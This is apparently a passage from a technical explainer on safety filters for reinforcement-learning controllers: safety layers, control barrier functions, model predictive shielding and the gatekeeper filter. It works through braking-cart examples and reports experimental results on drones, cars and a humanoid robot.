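The action a is a list of numbers, one for each motor or valve. A neural network computes g(s) from the state s. This list has the same length as a and gives the sensitivity of the signal to each number in a. The sensitivities can vary with the state in complicated ways, but in any one state the prediction is linear in the action, which keeps the correction simple.

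To train the network for each task, Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of random actions and minimised the squared error between the predicted and measured signals. A single hidden layer of 10 units was enough. They found that variety in the data mattered more than prediction accuracy. When they held one random action for a whole episode instead of drawing a new one at each step, the network predicted better but the safety layer worked less well.

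During reinforcement learning, the layer takes the policy's proposal and solves this problem at every step:

minimise ½ ‖a − proposed a‖² subject to cᵢ + gᵢ(s) · a ≤ Cᵢ for every signal i.

Such a problem, with a squared distance to minimise and linear limits, is called a quadratic program. General solvers work through it in repeated rounds of calculation. Dalal and colleagues avoid this by assuming that at most one limit forces a correction at any time. The solution is then a formula:

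λᵢ = max( 0, (cᵢ + gᵢ · proposed a − Cᵢ) / (gᵢ · gᵢ) )

corrected a = proposed a − λ g, using the signal with the largest λ.

Suppose a signal is at 0.85 with a limit of 0.90, the sensitivity is 0.1, and the policy proposes an action of 1. The predicted value is 0.95, which is 0.05 above the limit. So λ = 0.05 / 0.1² = 5, and the corrected action is 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. With this action, the predicted value is 0.90.

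When there are several inputs, the formula makes the largest changes to the most influential ones. With sensitivities of 0.1 and 0.2 and a proposal of (1, 1), the predicted value is 1.15 and λ is again 5. The corrected action is (0.5, 0), so the second input changes twice as much as the first.

### Four simulated tasks

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in simulation on a ball and a spaceship. The ball moves along a line or inside a cube and has to follow a target that jumps to a new place every two seconds. The policy sets the ball's velocity directly. The spaceship has to reach a fixed target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena, and the policy controls its thrusters. An episode ends immediately if the ball leaves its area or the spaceship's bow touches a wall.

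They trained the policies with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, either on its own, with a penalty for coming close to a boundary, or with the safety layer. They ran each version 10 times on each task, using a different random seed each time.

No run with the safety layer recorded a violation on any task. A significant share of episodes with the penalty ended in a violation, even though the researchers tried six widths for the penalty zone. The best width varied by task with no clear pattern, so a designer could not have chosen it in advance.

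The layer also sped up learning. In the spaceship tasks, the ship received a reward of 1,000 only when it reached the target, and every collision sent it back to the start. Plain DDPG never learned a reasonable policy there, and adding the penalty made the results worse. With the layer, the ship avoided collisions long enough to find the target and soon learned to reach it. These tasks favour the layer, though, because staying away from the walls doesn't keep the ship from the target.

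The count of zero violations covers the evaluation episodes that the researchers ran after each training episode. It excludes the 1,000 random episodes used to fit the model, which could also end in a violation. On a real plant, Dalal and colleagues expect a conservative controller to take over before a violation, with the layer's limit set below the true one.

### Momentum, damping and slack

The safety layer is a failure check, so in principle it has the same weakness as the failure check on the cart. Its model adds another weakness by predicting that the signal will not change when the action is zero. A cart coasting at 4 m/s gets 0.4 m closer to the wall in every step, but the model cannot represent this with any g(s), because g(s) multiplied by zero is zero.

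This does no harm in the ball tasks, where the action is the velocity and an action of zero more or less stops the ball. The spaceship has momentum, but it never hit a wall. Damping in the simulation helps explain this, because it slows a drifting ship. So does the safety margin: the researchers set the layer's limits inside the real ones, so it began to correct at a distance of 0.05 from the walls of a corridor 1 wide. For the ball, the margin was 0.1.

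If the slack is m, the layer starts to brake fully at a distance m from the wall. The undamped cart then stops in time only if v²/(2b) ≤ m, so its speed must not exceed √(2bm). With brakes of 2 m/s², a slack of 0.25 m protects the cart up to 1 m/s, while 4 m/s requires a slack of 4 m. A fixed slack must be large enough for the cart's top speed, so if that is 4 m/s, the layer keeps even a slow-moving cart 4 m from the wall. The region check avoids this because its stopping distance depends on the speed.

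Dalal and colleagues write that the goal might be intractable in general, because some actions have long-term effects, and they limit their claim to physical systems in which adjusting one or a few actions is enough.

### Several limits at once, and corrections that do not exist

The formula also assumes that only one limit matters at a time. Suppose a robot drives towards a corner, and two signals are each at 0.85 with a limit of 0.90. The first input changes only the first signal, the second input changes only the second, and both sensitivities are 0.1. If the proposed action is (1, 1), λ is 5 for both signals. The formula corrects for only one of them and returns (0.5, 1), which leaves the other at 0.95, over its limit. The full quadratic program would return (0.5, 0.5).

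Dalal and colleagues had no trouble with corners in their experiments. They also suggest combining two walls into one signal, the distance to the nearer wall. This worked about as well in a rudimentary test on the simplest task.

Computing the exact answer takes little computation when there are few inputs. *CALOS* (Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. Its safety layer enforces four limits on tilt and a fifth condition that makes the drone's tilt error and rotation die down. The policy controls three torques, so at most three independent conditions can bind at once. The layer tries all 26 possible combinations and keeps the valid solution closest to the torques the policy proposed, and it can do this in thousands of parallel simulations. Enforcing the conditions one after another worked much worse. The step that damps the rotation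 scaled the torque down towards zero just when the drone needed a large torque to recover, and in the stress test the drone rolled to 175°, almost upside down.

Finally, the formula assumes that a correction exists and that the machine can carry it out. The quadratic program of Dalal and colleagues puts no limits on the action. Suppose the signal is at 0.92, the limit is 0.90, the sensitivity is 0.01 and the policy proposes 1. The formula then returns −2. If the motor accepts only values from −1 to 1, the best available action is −1, which leaves the signal at 0.91, still above the limit.

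The same difficulty arises with the quadrotor. In the model of Cesareo and colleagues, the effect of a torque on the next tilt is proportional to the square of the time step, so a torque hardly changes the next tilt, just as the cart's brakes hardly change its next position. Their solver found a solution in every test, and the drone never exceeded its roll limit of 60° on the training path. When it started far from the path, however, it rolled to 99.9° under the exact solver and stayed beyond the limit for up to nine steps in a row. The program does not limit the torque, so the motors may not be able to produce the torque it calls for. Cesareo and colleagues suggest including starts far from the path in training.

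### Later tests on harder tasks

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, compared the safety layer with other methods on six simulated tasks. The table gives the percentage of steps that were unsafe after training, averaged over five seeds:

| Task | No protection | Safety layer |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 95.34 | 12.73 |
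| Cart-pole with a limit on angular velocity | 12.89 | 6.98 |
| Quadrotor on a circular path | 48.40 | 18.79 |
| Point robot among hazards | 5.41 | 5.17 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube past an obstacle | 12.56 | 6.28 |
| Car in traffic | 3.81 | 2.59 |

The layer reduced the average in every task but left it far above zero. It helped even less while the quadrotor was learning, when 39.44% of steps were unsafe with the layer and 42.22% without it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the limited benefit to errors in the linear model and to a correction that looks only one step ahead.

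However, the test put the layer at a disadvantage. Zhang and colleagues used a signal that is 1 when a step is unsafe and 0 otherwise, so that no method would depend on a signal designed by hand for each task. Dalal and colleagues designed their layer for quantities that change smoothly, such as the distance to a wall. The layer can't detect an approaching failure from a signal that stays at 0 until the failure happens.

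*GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports that the linear model loses accuracy on robots with highly nonlinear dynamics, such as a simulated ant, and that safety costs then rise significantly. The model also makes errors because a trained policy visits states that random actions rarely reach. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) therefore keeps training the model alongside the policy, although Dalal and colleagues had seen no benefit from this on their tasks.

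Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, tried the safety layer on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. The drone had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds, inside position limits slightly smaller than the figure itself. Learning with the layer did not converge. The researchers suggest that the task had too many dimensions and made safety too hard to ensure. Constrained policy optimization, which limits expected cost and has no one-step check, did not converge either, so the result is stronger evidence that the task was difficult than that one-step lookahead was at fault. A filter that planned 20 steps ahead with a model of the drone worked on the same task, with violations in about 0.2% of training steps.

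### Repairs and replacements

*Safety Guided Policy Optimization*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, addresses this problem by looking further ahead. It keeps the linear form but predicts the signal 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21 steps ahead, assuming the robot follows its current policy after the first action. It also adds a term that does not depend on the action, so the model can represent a cart that keeps rolling. If no action satisfies all five predictions, the layer drops the most distant one and tries again. This prioritises the nearest danger, but it can discard an early warning when the robot needs it.

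In a simulated navigation task, violations fell as Kim and colleagues added predictions further into the future, and the score hardly changed. The original safety layer still allowed violations at the end of training. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its lack of a training term that pulls the policy towards the corrected actions. Without this term, the policy can propose actions far from those the robot executes, and the predictions become less accurate.

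*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* replaces the measured signal with a learned estimate of whether a four-legged robot will stay upright for the next H steps. The correction is still a one-line formula, but its denominator has an extra term that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. In the earlier example, the signal was 0.85, the limit was 0.90, and the denominator was 0.1² = 0.01. If the extra term is also 0.01, the correction is half as large and the action becomes 0.75, which gives a predicted value of 0.925, still above the limit. The extra term prevents extreme corrections when the limit is out of reach, but it also weakens corrections when the estimate is uncertain. The method partly compensates by basing its estimate on the more pessimistic of several networks.

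In the same experiments, a horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the best compromise in simulation. At 50 steps, the estimate was harder to learn and often too cautious on unfamiliar ground, and the robot tended to do worse.

Other methods return to the region check. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still corrects actions with a quadratic program, but sets the program's limits by simulating what a safety controller would do after the first step.

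It is also possible to keep the one-step prediction and change the signal. Zhao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that under a signal chosen by the user, some states may have no safe action at all. For robots moving on a plane, they therefore construct a signal that combines the distance to an obstacle with the speed of approach. Applied to the cart, and leaving out small terms for the time step, it gives the condition:

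d ≥ k v, with k at least (top speed) / (maximum braking).

With a top speed of 4 m/s and braking of 2 m/s², k is 2 seconds. The region is safe because full braking reduces the required distance kv by 4 metres each second, and the cart never approaches the wall faster than that. The region is also conservative, since the required distance at 4 m/s is twice the stopping distance.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a safe action always exists under this signal, provided that the robot can accelerate and brake hard enough and never has more than one obstacle dangerously close. Their method needs only a simulator that returns the next state for any action, not equations for the robot. In Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated navigation tasks, it had no violations and earned about 95% of the reward of leading safe-learning methods.

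## Barrier functions: limiting how fast danger is approached

The region check lets a system use its whole safety margin in one step. When the cart is 5 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, the check allows it to accelerate at full power, even though it must then brake almost immediately. A barrier function makes the filter act earlier by limiting how much of the remaining margin each step may use.

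### The barrier condition

A barrier function h assigns a number to every state. The number is zero or positive inside a safe region and negative outside it. For the braking cart we can use the value from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the distance left after an emergency stop:

h = d − v² / (2b)

*Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the condition for systems that move in discrete steps. In every state of the region, some available action must satisfy

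h(next) ≥ (1 − α) × h(now), where 0 < α ≤ 1,

and the filter executes only actions that satisfy it. With α = 0.2, no step may reduce h by more than 20%. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, so the system stays in the region. After k steps, h is still at least (1 − α)ᵏ times its starting value.

With α = 1 the right-hand side is zero, and the condition is simply the region check. A smaller α rules out more actions. At 5 m and 4 m/s, the cart with 2 m/s² brakes has h = 5 − 16/4 = 1, so α = 0.2 requires at least 0.8 after the next 0.1 s:

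| Action | h after the step | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| accelerate at 2 m/s² | 0.18 | accepts | refuses |
| coast | 0.60 | accepts | refuses |
| brake at 1 m/s² | 0.80 | accepts | just accepts |
| brake at 2 m/s² | 1.00 | accepts | accepts |

The filter with the smaller α brakes earlier but more gently. Suppose the cart can choose any acceleration or braking up to 2 m/s², and the task policy always proposes full acceleration. If the filter executes the closest value that passes, it does the following (in m/s²):

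| Time | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | accelerate at 2.0 | brake at 1.0 |
| 0.1 s | brake at 1.1 | brake at 1.2 |
| 0.2 s | brake at 2.0 | brake at 1.3 |
| 0.5 s | brake at 2.0 | brake at 1.6 |
| 1 s | brake at 2.0 | brake at 1.8 |

The drawback is that the filter interferes in more states. At 4 m/s, it forbids full acceleration within 8.1 m of the wall if α = 0.2, but only within about 4.8 m if α = 1. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) describe the same difference between filters that typically act only at the edge of a safe region and barrier filters, whose intervention the designer can tune. Their method turns an existing convex safe region into a barrier function, so the designer doesn't have to find a formula for h.

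A very small α can leave no admissible action. The cart avoids this problem because full braking keeps h constant, which satisfies the condition for any α, but other systems may have no action that does this. *Enhancing Feasibility and Safety of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2021) compared three controllers that plan several steps ahead under barrier conditions. With α = 0.05, two of them found no admissible plan from the starting state. Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, point out that with a large α, the condition may never affect the controller's choice.

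### Continuous time

In continuous time, the condition limits the rate at which h falls:

dh/dt ≥ −κh, where κ > 0.

For short steps of length Δt, α is roughly κΔt, so α = 0.2 with steps of 0.1 s corresponds to κ = 2 per second. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) allows κh to be replaced by any increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0.

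The barrier condition is a compromise that lets h fall quickly where it is large but not at all where it is zero. Some earlier methods did not let h fall anywhere, which stops a system from approaching the edge of its safe region even when it is far away. By Nagumo's theorem, preventing h from falling only at the edge is enough for safety, but a controller that acts only there changes its output abruptly and may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth.

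For the cart, with u as the deceleration, h changes at the rate −v + vu/b. The condition therefore becomes:

u ≥ b × (1 − κh/v)

At h = 1 m, v = 4 m/s and κ = 2, this requires a deceleration of at least 1 m/s², half the cart's maximum. The discrete-step calculation gave almost the same answer.

### Finding the nearest admissible action

Like the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, a barrier filter usually solves a quadratic program at every step:

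minimise ‖u − proposed u‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −κh and the limits of the actuators.

Actuators are the motors, brakes or valves that carry out an action. The rate dh/dt is linear in u whenever u enters the equations of motion linearly, as forces and torques usually do. This linearity keeps the program easy to solve even when h is a curved function of the state. The barrier condition also accounts for changes that occur without any action. For the cart, this is the term −v, which the safety layer's model could not represent.

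In discrete time the optimization problem is harder, because the cart's next h depends on the square of its next speed, and therefore on the square of the action. Zeng and colleagues note that the problem is generally no longer convex unless h is linear, so a solver may not find the best solution.

Ames and colleagues used a quadratic program for adaptive cruise control, in which a car holds a set speed but slows down behind other traffic. The program can miss the target speed, but it must satisfy the safety condition, a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the car ahead. In simulation, the car started 150 m behind a slower one, reached its desired speed of 22 m/s, and then slowed to the other car's speed to maintain the gap. However, the program commanded accelerations outside typical comfort limits because its barrier function did not account for those limits.

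### Why a valid barrier function is hard to find

The obvious choice of h often fails when the actuators have limits. For example, let h be the cart's distance from the wall, h = d, with α = 0.2. At 4 m/s, the filter first blocks acceleration at about 2 m, although the cart needs 4 m to stop. If the cart then brakes fully, one step later it is 1.61 m from the wall and moving at 3.8 m/s. Another step of full braking would leave it at 1.24 m, below the required 1.29 m, so no available action satisfies the filter's condition. Distance is not a valid barrier function here because many states with h ≥ 0 are irrecoverable.

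In continuous time, the difficulty is that the distance changes at the rate −v, which does not depend directly on braking. Ames and colleagues give a general way to construct a barrier function for such quantities, but it assumes that the actuators have no limits, and they called the case with limits an open question. For cruise control, they worked out barrier functions by hand that include the braking distance. Their lane-keeping function has the same form as the cart's h, with sideways acceleration in place of braking.

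Nearly a decade later, *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) still describes finding a barrier function as hard, especially with limited actuators. The paper studies a car whose left and right wheels have different grip. Braking each side as hard as possible stops the car quickly but can make it spin, while braking both sides equally avoids the turning force but lengthens the stop. The paper constructs the barrier function from a safety controller that keeps the car from spinning.

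For linear systems with linear safety limits, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that certifies whether the quadratic program has a solution throughout a region. Without such a certificate, it may become clear that the program has no solution only while the machine is running. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that even then, a general-purpose solver can have difficulty distinguishing a safety condition that no action satisfies from a numerical failure. The paper's solver finishes in a limited number of steps and detects when no admissible action exists.

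A common workaround adds a slack variable, which lets the program violate the condition but heavily penalizes violations. The program then always returns an action, but *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that this gives up the safety guarantee.

### An early combination with reinforcement learning

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, combined a barrier filter with a learner that has no model of its own. The filter starts from a rough model of the machine and adds a correction for the dynamics that the model leaves out. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns both an estimate and its uncertainty, learns this correction from data. The filter then requires:

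predicted h(next) − k × uncertainty ≥ (1 − α) × h(now) − slack

Suppose h is now 1, α is 0.2 and the model predicts 0.85 for the next step. With an uncertainty of 0.04 and k = 2, the cautious estimate is 0.77, which is below the required 0.8, so the filter rejects an action that it would have accepted under a perfect model. As data accumulates and the uncertainty shrinks, the filter accepts more actions.

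The slack is zero unless the actuators are too weak to satisfy the condition. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the slack never exceeds some value ε, h never falls below −ε/α. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.2, for example, h can fall no lower than −0.05. They say this guarantee holds with the same probability as the Gaussian process's confidence interval, such as 95% for k = 2. But that probability applies to a single prediction, and to cover a whole run, the interval would have to hold in every state the system visits.

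Cheng and colleagues also changed how the policy learns. In a simple design, the learner improves its own proposals even though the machine executes corrected ones. Suppose the policy proposes accelerating the cart at 2 m/s² and the filter makes it brake at 1 m/s², a correction of −3 m/s². They train a second neural network to reproduce the accumulated corrections and add its output to later proposals, so the next round of learning starts near the braking action the cart took. The filter still checks the sum, so errors in this network don't weaken the safety guarantee, but they do invalidate a separate guarantee on the reward.

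In the first of two simulated tests, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright while the filter's model overstated its mass and length by 40%. Two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, severely violated the limit on their own. With the filter, neither ever violated it, and both learned faster. Early policies held the pendulum near the limit, where the filter kept correcting them, but the corrections fell to zero by the end of training. The motor could exert about three and a half times gravity's torque at the limit, so this was a weak test of the assumption that a safe action exists.

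In the second test, the learner controlled the fourth of five cars in congested traffic. Almost all trials without the filter had collisions, even late in training. The filtered cars always kept the required 2 m gap. DDPG never learned to drive well in this task, but it stayed safe with the filter. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that all this depends on someone supplying a valid h.

### CBF-RL: a filter for training only

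A filter of this kind must normally keep running after training. This is difficult on a humanoid robot, which has limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own state. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the filter only in simulated training and teaches the policy to work without it.

They apply the barrier to a much simpler model than the full robot, such as a point on the floor whose velocity v the policy chooses. Let ∇h be the direction in which h rises fastest. The filter leaves v alone if ∇h · v ≥ −κh. Otherwise it corrects v with the same kind of formula as the safety layer:

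safe v = v + ∇h × (−κh − ∇h · v) / (∇h · ∇h)

If the robot is 0.5 m from an obstacle, κ is 1 and the policy outputs a velocity of 1 m/s straight toward it, the filter cuts the speed to 0.5 m/s. It leaves sideways motion unchanged. The formula takes little enough computation to use in thousands of simulations running in parallel.

The learner also receives an extra reward at every step:

max(∇h · v + κh, 0) + exp(−‖v − safe v‖² / σ²) − 1

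The second part, the exponential minus 1, is zero when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 as the correction grows. In the example, with σ = 0.5, it is about −0.63. This penalises the policy for its unsafe proposal even though the filter prevented the collision. The first part rewards any proposal that satisfies the condition with a margin, so it also encourages the policy to keep well away from obstacles.

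The filter uses the continuous-time condition, while a simulator advances in steps. Between steps, h can fall further than its initial rate suggests. Yang and colleagues prove a bound on the damage for the point model:

h after k steps ≥ (1 − κΔt)ᵏ × h at the start − μ / (κΔt)

Here μ is the largest error that the straight-line estimate of h makes in one step. As Δt shrinks, μ shrinks faster than Δt, so the last term goes to zero. With κ = 2, steps of 0.005 s and an error of at most 0.01 mm per step, h can fall at most 1 mm below zero. The proof assumes that h is smooth, that κΔt is at most 1 and that the filtered system stays within a bounded set. In the navigation task, h is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall. This distance is not smooth where the nearest one changes, so the theorem does not strictly cover the task.

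### What each part contributes

In that task, a point robot had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. Yang and colleagues trained policies with the filter, the extra reward, both or neither, and tested them in 1,000 random layouts. They repeated the comparison with random disturbances to the velocity, scaled to 20% of the top speed. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal:

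| Training | Filter during the test | No disturbances | Disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | yes | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Filter and reward | no | 92.7 | 91.7 |
| Reward only | no | 91.9 | 87.6 |
| Filter only | yes | 98.8 | 96.7 |
| Filter only | no | 38.7 | 36.8 |
| Neither | no | 51.4 | 55.0 |

When tested without the filter, a policy trained with the filter but not the extra reward did worse than a policy that had never had a filter, because it had learned to depend on the corrections. Most of the success without a filter came from the extra reward. Training with both the reward and the filter, rather than the reward alone, raised success by only 0.8 percentage points in the undisturbed test, which could be chance in 1,000 runs, but by 4.1 points with disturbances. The filter also prevented violations during training and sped up convergence.

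Removing the filter from the best policy still raised the share of failed runs, from 1.0% to 7.3% without disturbances and from 1.0% to 8.3% with them.

### A humanoid robot without its filter

Yang and colleagues then trained policies in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real robot without further training. For obstacle avoidance, h was the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle, with both treated as round. For stair climbing, h was the distance between the swinging foot and the face of the next step, so that the robot would not catch its toes.

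The real robot avoided obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It located obstacles with a camera but climbed stairs without vision, relying on sensors in its body. It climbed wooden stairs 14 cm high, outdoor concrete stairs, and steps 30 cm high. A policy trained without the barrier terms stumbled on the 30 cm steps. The stair training also adjusted the rewards for lifting the feet and penalised the force on the swinging foot, so the barrier may not explain the whole difference. These runs show that the method can work on hardware, but they don't measure how often it fails.

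Without the filter, h is no longer guaranteed to stay non-negative, because the proof requires every executed action to satisfy the barrier condition and nothing checks this after deployment. The theorem on discrete steps also assumes a filter, so it does not provide the guarantee either. In an unfamiliar situation, the policy may propose an unsafe action, and the robot will carry it out.

The operator also can no longer change the safety rules without retraining. With a filter, engineers can add a forbidden zone or lower α by editing the condition. For this reason, in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots*, Morton, Mohnot and Pavone (2026) keep the constraints active while the robot runs. They say that learned humanoid controllers have particular difficulty with limits specified after training, and they enforce these limits in real time with barrier functions and a model of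 the robot's whole body.

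## Safety controllers that take over

A barrier filter needs a formula for a safe region, but few machines have a known formula. It is often easier to describe a manoeuvre that ends safely, such as braking until the cart stops. A safety controller carries out such a manoeuvre, and a filter can test whether a state is safe by simulating the manoeuvre from that state.

### What makes a safety controller valid

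Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, compare three filters of this kind and define what a safety controller must do in all of them. The designer first chooses a terminal set, which is a small safe region that is already known, such as the states in which the cart stands still. A valid safety controller has two properties:

- Once the system is in the terminal set, the controller keeps it there.
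- From every state in some area around the terminal set, the controller brings the system into the set within a fixed time, without a failure on the way.

The states from which a safety controller succeeds form its recovery region. This is itself a safe region, because a controller that reaches the terminal set from one state also reaches it from every later state on the same path. A simulation of a few seconds can therefore establish safety for all time if it ends in the terminal set. Hans and colleagues, by contrast, had to rely on a fitted estimate for their turbine. A better controller might still save the system from a state outside the recovery region.

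Standing still works as a terminal set for a cart, but a fixed-wing aeroplane stalls if it stops. For the aeroplane, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, suggest a circle that it can keep flying at a safe height. For a spacecraft near another one, they use elliptical orbits around the neighbour. In their model, a craft with the right position and speed stays on such an orbit forever with its engines off.

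A running robot would topple if it froze in mid-stride, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) splits the robot's safety controller into two parts. A recovery policy slows the robot until it stands upright, and an equilibrium policy keeps it standing. The equilibrium policy matters because many rest positions are unstable. For example, a pole balanced on a cart falls at the slightest push unless something corrects it. Bastani therefore computes an area around the balance point within which a simple feedback rule provably holds the pole up, and uses this area as the terminal set.

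### Model predictive shielding

Bastani's filter, called model predictive shielding, decides at every step whether the task policy or the safety controller acts:

1. The task policy proposes an action, and the filter simulates one step with it.
2. From the resulting state, the filter simulates the safety controller for up to N steps.
3. If the simulation reaches the terminal set without passing through a failure state, the system executes the proposed action.
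4. Otherwise, the system executes the safety controller's action for its current state.

The proof of safety is again by induction. Suppose the system starts in the recovery region and is still there at step t. If the filter accepts the proposal, it has already checked by simulation that the next state is in the recovery region. If the filter rejects it, the safety controller acts, and the next state lies on a path that leads to the terminal set. Either way, the system is in the recovery region at step t + 1, and this region contains no failure states.

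As with the region check, the model must be correct but the task policy can be anything. Bastani's version also assumes a deterministic system. The safety controller doesn't have to work everywhere, because the filter uses it only where a simulation has succeeded. Designers can therefore train the recovery policy with reinforcement learning without verifying it.

Take the cart again, with steps of 0.1 s and brakes of 2 m/s². The safety controller brakes fully, and the task policy always proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s²:

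| Time | Distance | Speed | Simulation: accelerate for one step, then brake | Action executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5.00 m | 4.0 m/s | stops 0.18 m from the wall | accelerate |
| 0.1 s | 4.59 m | 4.2 m/s | hits the wall at 1.6 m/s | brake |
| 0.2 s | 4.18 m | 4.0 m/s | hits the wall at 1.6 m/s | brake |
| 1.8 s | 0.34 m | 0.8 m/s | stops just at the wall | accelerate |
| 1.9 s | 0.25 m | 1.0 m/s | hits the wall at 0.9 m/s | brake |

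The cart stops at the wall after 2.4 s. The filter accepts the same actions as the region check with d ≥ v²/4, without being given that formula.

This works so well because full braking succeeds from every state in the cart's largest safe region. A safety controller that brakes at only 1 m/s² has a smaller recovery region. At 10 m from the wall, it limits the cart to 4.5 m/s instead of 6.3 m/s. A short simulation also restricts the cart. Twenty steps of braking reduce its speed by 4 m/s, so with N = 20 the filter rejects any action that would take the cart above 4 m/s, even on an empty track a kilometre long.

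Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move to the right while keeping its pole within 0.15 radians of upright. On 200-step runs, the same length as in training, the learned policy was safe without the filter, which only lowered its reward. On 1,000-step runs, almost every state the unfiltered policy visited was unsafe, while the filtered policy stayed safe throughout. A version without the recovery policy was just as safe but hardly moved, because the cart could never leave the terminal set. The filter used a polynomial approximation of the dynamics, so the formal guarantee did not strictly cover these runs.

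### Planning an escape at every step

Model predictive shielding tests one fixed manoeuvre. A predictive safety filter instead searches for any sequence of N actions that keeps the system out of failure states and ends in the terminal set. Among all such sequences, it picks the one whose first action is closest to the proposal:

minimise ‖first action − proposed action‖² subject to the model, the safety limits and a final state in the terminal set.

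The system executes the first action, and the filter plans again at the next step. If a valid plan existed at the start, one always exists later, because the filter can drop the first action from the previous plan and add a final action that keeps the system in the terminal set.

When the cart is at 4.59 m and 4.2 m/s, this filter brakes at about 1.1 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², because, of the actions that still let the cart stop, that one is closest to the proposal. With the same terminal set and an equally long prediction, the predictive filter also accepts every proposal that model predictive shielding accepts, since the safety controller's manoeuvre is one of the sequences the filter can choose. However, the filter must solve an optimization problem at every step, and for a nonlinear machine the solver may miss a valid plan.

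Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, built a safety filter for a 1:28 scale model car on a track 80 cm wide. The filter planned 60 steps ahead, 80 times a second, so each plan covered 0.75 s. Its terminal set contained states close to the centre line at a steady speed, from which a simple steering rule could follow the track, so plans did not have to end with the car stopped.

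A human driver deliberately steered towards the walls, and the filter kept the car on the track. The researchers then trained a neural network on the real car to imitate an expert controller. The filter intervened often in the first round of training, when the network's steering would have cut the track's corners, and made almost no large corrections by the fifth round.

But their guarantee is incomplete. They proved that the terminal set is safe for a simplified model, and tested the full model by searching for a counterexample from 1,000 random starting points. The proof also excludes places where the track's curvature changes. They allowed the solver to violate the track limits and the terminal condition at a penalty, so that it would always return an action.

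### Backup barrier functions

A simulated manoeuvre can also supply the barrier function, which designers find hard to write down. A backup barrier function sets h to the smallest safety margin along the safety controller's simulated path, including the margin by which the path ends inside the terminal set. For the cart, the smallest distance to the wall under full braking is d − v²/(2b), the same h as in the previous section.

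From there, the filter works like any other barrier filter. It uses the safety controller only to compute the limits on the action and never switches to it. It can therefore slow the cart gradually, whereas model predictive shielding lets the cart accelerate and then brakes fully.

The filter needs extra computation because it must calculate how the whole simulated path would change if the current state changed slightly. The standard method solves n + n² differential equations for a system with n state variables, so a machine with 12 variables needs 156 equations.

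### gatekeeper: trying several moments for the takeover

All the filters so far can reject a harmless proposal. Suppose a car is driving in a clear lane with another car alongside, and the safety controller's manoeuvre is to change to the empty lane beyond that other car. A lane change now would cause a collision, so model predictive shielding rejects the task policy's plan to drive straight on, even though the road ahead is free and the lane change will be possible a few seconds later.

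A filter called gatekeeper simulates the task policy followed by the safety controller, with the takeover at several different times. It searches for the latest takeover that still leads safely to the terminal set. If it finds one, the task policy stays in control. Model predictive shielding is the special case that simulates only a takeover after one step.

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the task policy unchanged in every state where model predictive shielding does, because the options gatekeeper tries include having the safety controller take over after one step. Gatekeeper also leaves the policy unchanged wherever a backup barrier filter does, except possibly at the boundary of that set of states.

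They compared the three filters in two simulations. In the first, a robot had to get through a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly passed along it at twice the robot's top speed. The safety controller drove the robot into a pocket at the side. The second was the highway scene described above. The table gives averages over five runs:

| | Backup barrier function | Model predictive shielding | gatekeeper |
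|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: time under the task policy | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: reached the goal | no | no | yes |
| Hallway: computation per decision | 10.33 ms | 1.31 ms | 10.86 ms |
| Highway: time under the task policy | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Highway: reached the goal | yes | yes | yes |
| Highway: computation per decision | 27.90 ms | 2.64 ms | 3.63 ms |

In the hallway, the first two filters sent the robot back into the pocket every time the obstacle approached, so the robot stayed safe but never reached its destination. Running gatekeeper's simulations in parallel reduced its computation time to 1.30 ms in the hallway and 2.97 ms on the highway.

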